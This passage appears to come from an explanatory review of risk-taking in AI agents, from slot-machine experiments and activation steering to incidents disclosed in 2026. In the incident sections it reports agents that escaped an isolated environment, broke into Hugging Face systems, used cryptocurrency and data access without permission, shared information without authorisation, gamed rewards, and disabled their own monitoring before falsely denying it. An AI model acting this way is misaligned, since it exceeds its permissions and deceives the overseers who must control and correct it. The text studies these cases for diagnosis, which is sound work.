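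The models often raised their targets during play, although a target should help a gambler stop. Counting only targets that a model stated outright, they did so in 25–37% of games with the goal prompt and almost none without it. Simply telling models to maximise their final balance did not make bankruptcy more common in this task. In the slot-machine games, an instruction to maximise expected value reduced the harm from free stakes in every model that received one. Clear instructions about what to value may therefore protect an agent better than a target it can change.

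### Reading risk and changing it

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler features. After they removed the effects of balance and round number, these features accounted for 17% of the variation in the share Gemma bet on the slot machine and 11% for Llama.

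Adding activity along the direction the researchers had used to read the risk did not change the bets. They then built another direction from the difference between each model's bold and cautious bets. Adding it made both models bet more, and removing it lowered the share they bet by 4 to 5 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues that activity linked to a model's descriptions of risk differs from activity that changes its choices.

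The second direction influences betting, but it may not represent a general appetite for risk. In Gemma, researchers tested ten combinations of a direction and a task. Seven changed betting as predicted, one fewer than the pass mark they had set in advance.

### Why gambling is not novelty seeking

A slot machine offers the same choice every round, so an agent attracted to novelty should stop playing, but these models continued. Some of the prompts did not give the odds, and the models may have kept playing to learn them. That cannot explain why they raised their stakes after losing, because a $5 bet provides as much information about the odds as a $100 bet. The behaviour looks more like risk-taking combined with perseveration. In people, too, the one study that Maples-Keller and colleagues cite found almost no correlation between pathological gambling and sensation seeking.

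Labels can obscure this difference. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Out of a possible 50 rounds, the rich character played 1.1 on average and the poor character played 37.4. In about 80% of the poor character's rounds, the model chose "curious" from a list of five emotional states.

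Little suggests that curiosity kept the model playing. Its estimate of the risk hardly changed from round to round, and it rated a machine that paid half the time only slightly fairer than one that paid 35% of the time (60 against 54 out of 100). Dubedy concludes that the model chose the label to fit a decision it had already made. The evidence that the decision came before the label is indirect, because the model gave both in the same reply. The prompts also told the poor character to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk, so wealth alone may not explain the difference. A planned "Explorer" character would have been more relevant to novelty, but a content filter blocked its prompt.

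### Incidents disclosed in 2026

Real incidents show what more capable agents do on long tasks, but researchers have less control over the causes than in slot-machine experiments, which are simple enough to repeat. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents acting against instructions or without authorisation, most of them from May or June. In one case, a "highly persistent" model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially denied it access. In another, a model paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency it had no permission to use.

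In the most serious incident, in July, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that were supposed to work separately also shared information and helped each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four contributing patterns: cheating to obtain reward, persisting at apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

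ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Even if the motive was benign, an agent that disables its monitoring while trying to finish a job can still do harm. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the cause was excessive zeal in following instructions or a tendency to evade monitoring.

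### Novelty, persistence or poor limits

Little in these reports suggests an attraction to novelty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the nearest example, a model that found a resource missing and began to look through other computers "without a good reason to do so". But the missing resource may have started an ordinary search. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents drifted away from their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. They explored widely, apparently to find things they could use.

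Persistence explains more of that incident. Before it happened, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents also kept working for days after they had the correct answer because they wrongly expected the grader to require more, and the extra work did not improve their scores.

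The agents' behavior only partly resembles perseveration in mice. A perseverating mouse keeps handling the same object, while these agents kept the same goal but explored one method after another. A reward for novelty might therefore have made them more inventive without causing them to persist.

The agents' persistence might also have been a reasonable response to their rewards. Suppose success earns 1, stopping earns 0 and further attempts carry no penalty. An agent with one chance in 1,000 of succeeding should continue, because its expected reward is 0.001 if it continues and 0 if it stops. If truthfully reporting that the task was impossible earned 0.2, the agent should stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give them the option to disengage, which a mouse seems to have.

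Training may also have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. Forlini reports that in the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect instead of consistently flagging its conduct.

Poorly set limits explain the October cases better, at least if the agents misread their instructions. Limits can also weaken during a task. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. But unclear limits can't explain everything, because the government website had refused the request, and the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether its actions were ethical before it went ahead.

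Persistence also makes weaknesses in a barrier matter more. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but a model that keeps trying for an hour is more likely to find a weakness in it.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in an agent's logs and a different response to changes in its situation:

| Explanation | What the logs should contain | What should reduce the behaviour |
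|---|---|---|
| Novelty seeking | Visits to unfamiliar places that are no use for the task, becoming rarer as the places become familiar | Making those places familiar beforehand |
| Perseveration | Work on the same goal long after progress has stopped | A rewarded option to stop |
| Poorly set limits | Actions that an instruction or permission appears to allow | A clear prohibition, repeated on long tasks |
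| Reward for cheating | Methods that earned reward in training | A grader that detects and penalises them |

Published incident reports rarely contain enough information to fill in such a table. Investigators would need the full sequence of actions, the instructions and permissions in force at each point, and the rewards the model received in training. They would also need records of ordinary runs, because nobody reports an agent that opens an unfamiliar file, finds nothing and goes back to work. A list of incidents could therefore miss harmless novelty seeking altogether. Estimating how often persistence does harm also requires a count of the persistent agents that did none.

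An agent's written reasoning helps explain why it acted, but GPT-4.1's "curious" labels and the false denial in October are reasons not to treat it as a full account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more thorough approach. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and wants outside experts to be able to analyse the training data and run the models themselves.

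Running the model matters most, because investigators could then recreate a situation and change one thing at a time. OpenAI did something similar in its hacking tests when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. This is strong evidence that an agent's surroundings affect its behavior, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clearer limits.

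A replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, so investigators would have to run each version many times. To test for novelty seeking, they could give the agent a task it can easily finish and access to an unfamiliar system that does not help with the task. An agent attracted to novelty should investigate the system, but less often if it has seen it before, whereas one that only persists at its task should leave the system alone once the task is done.
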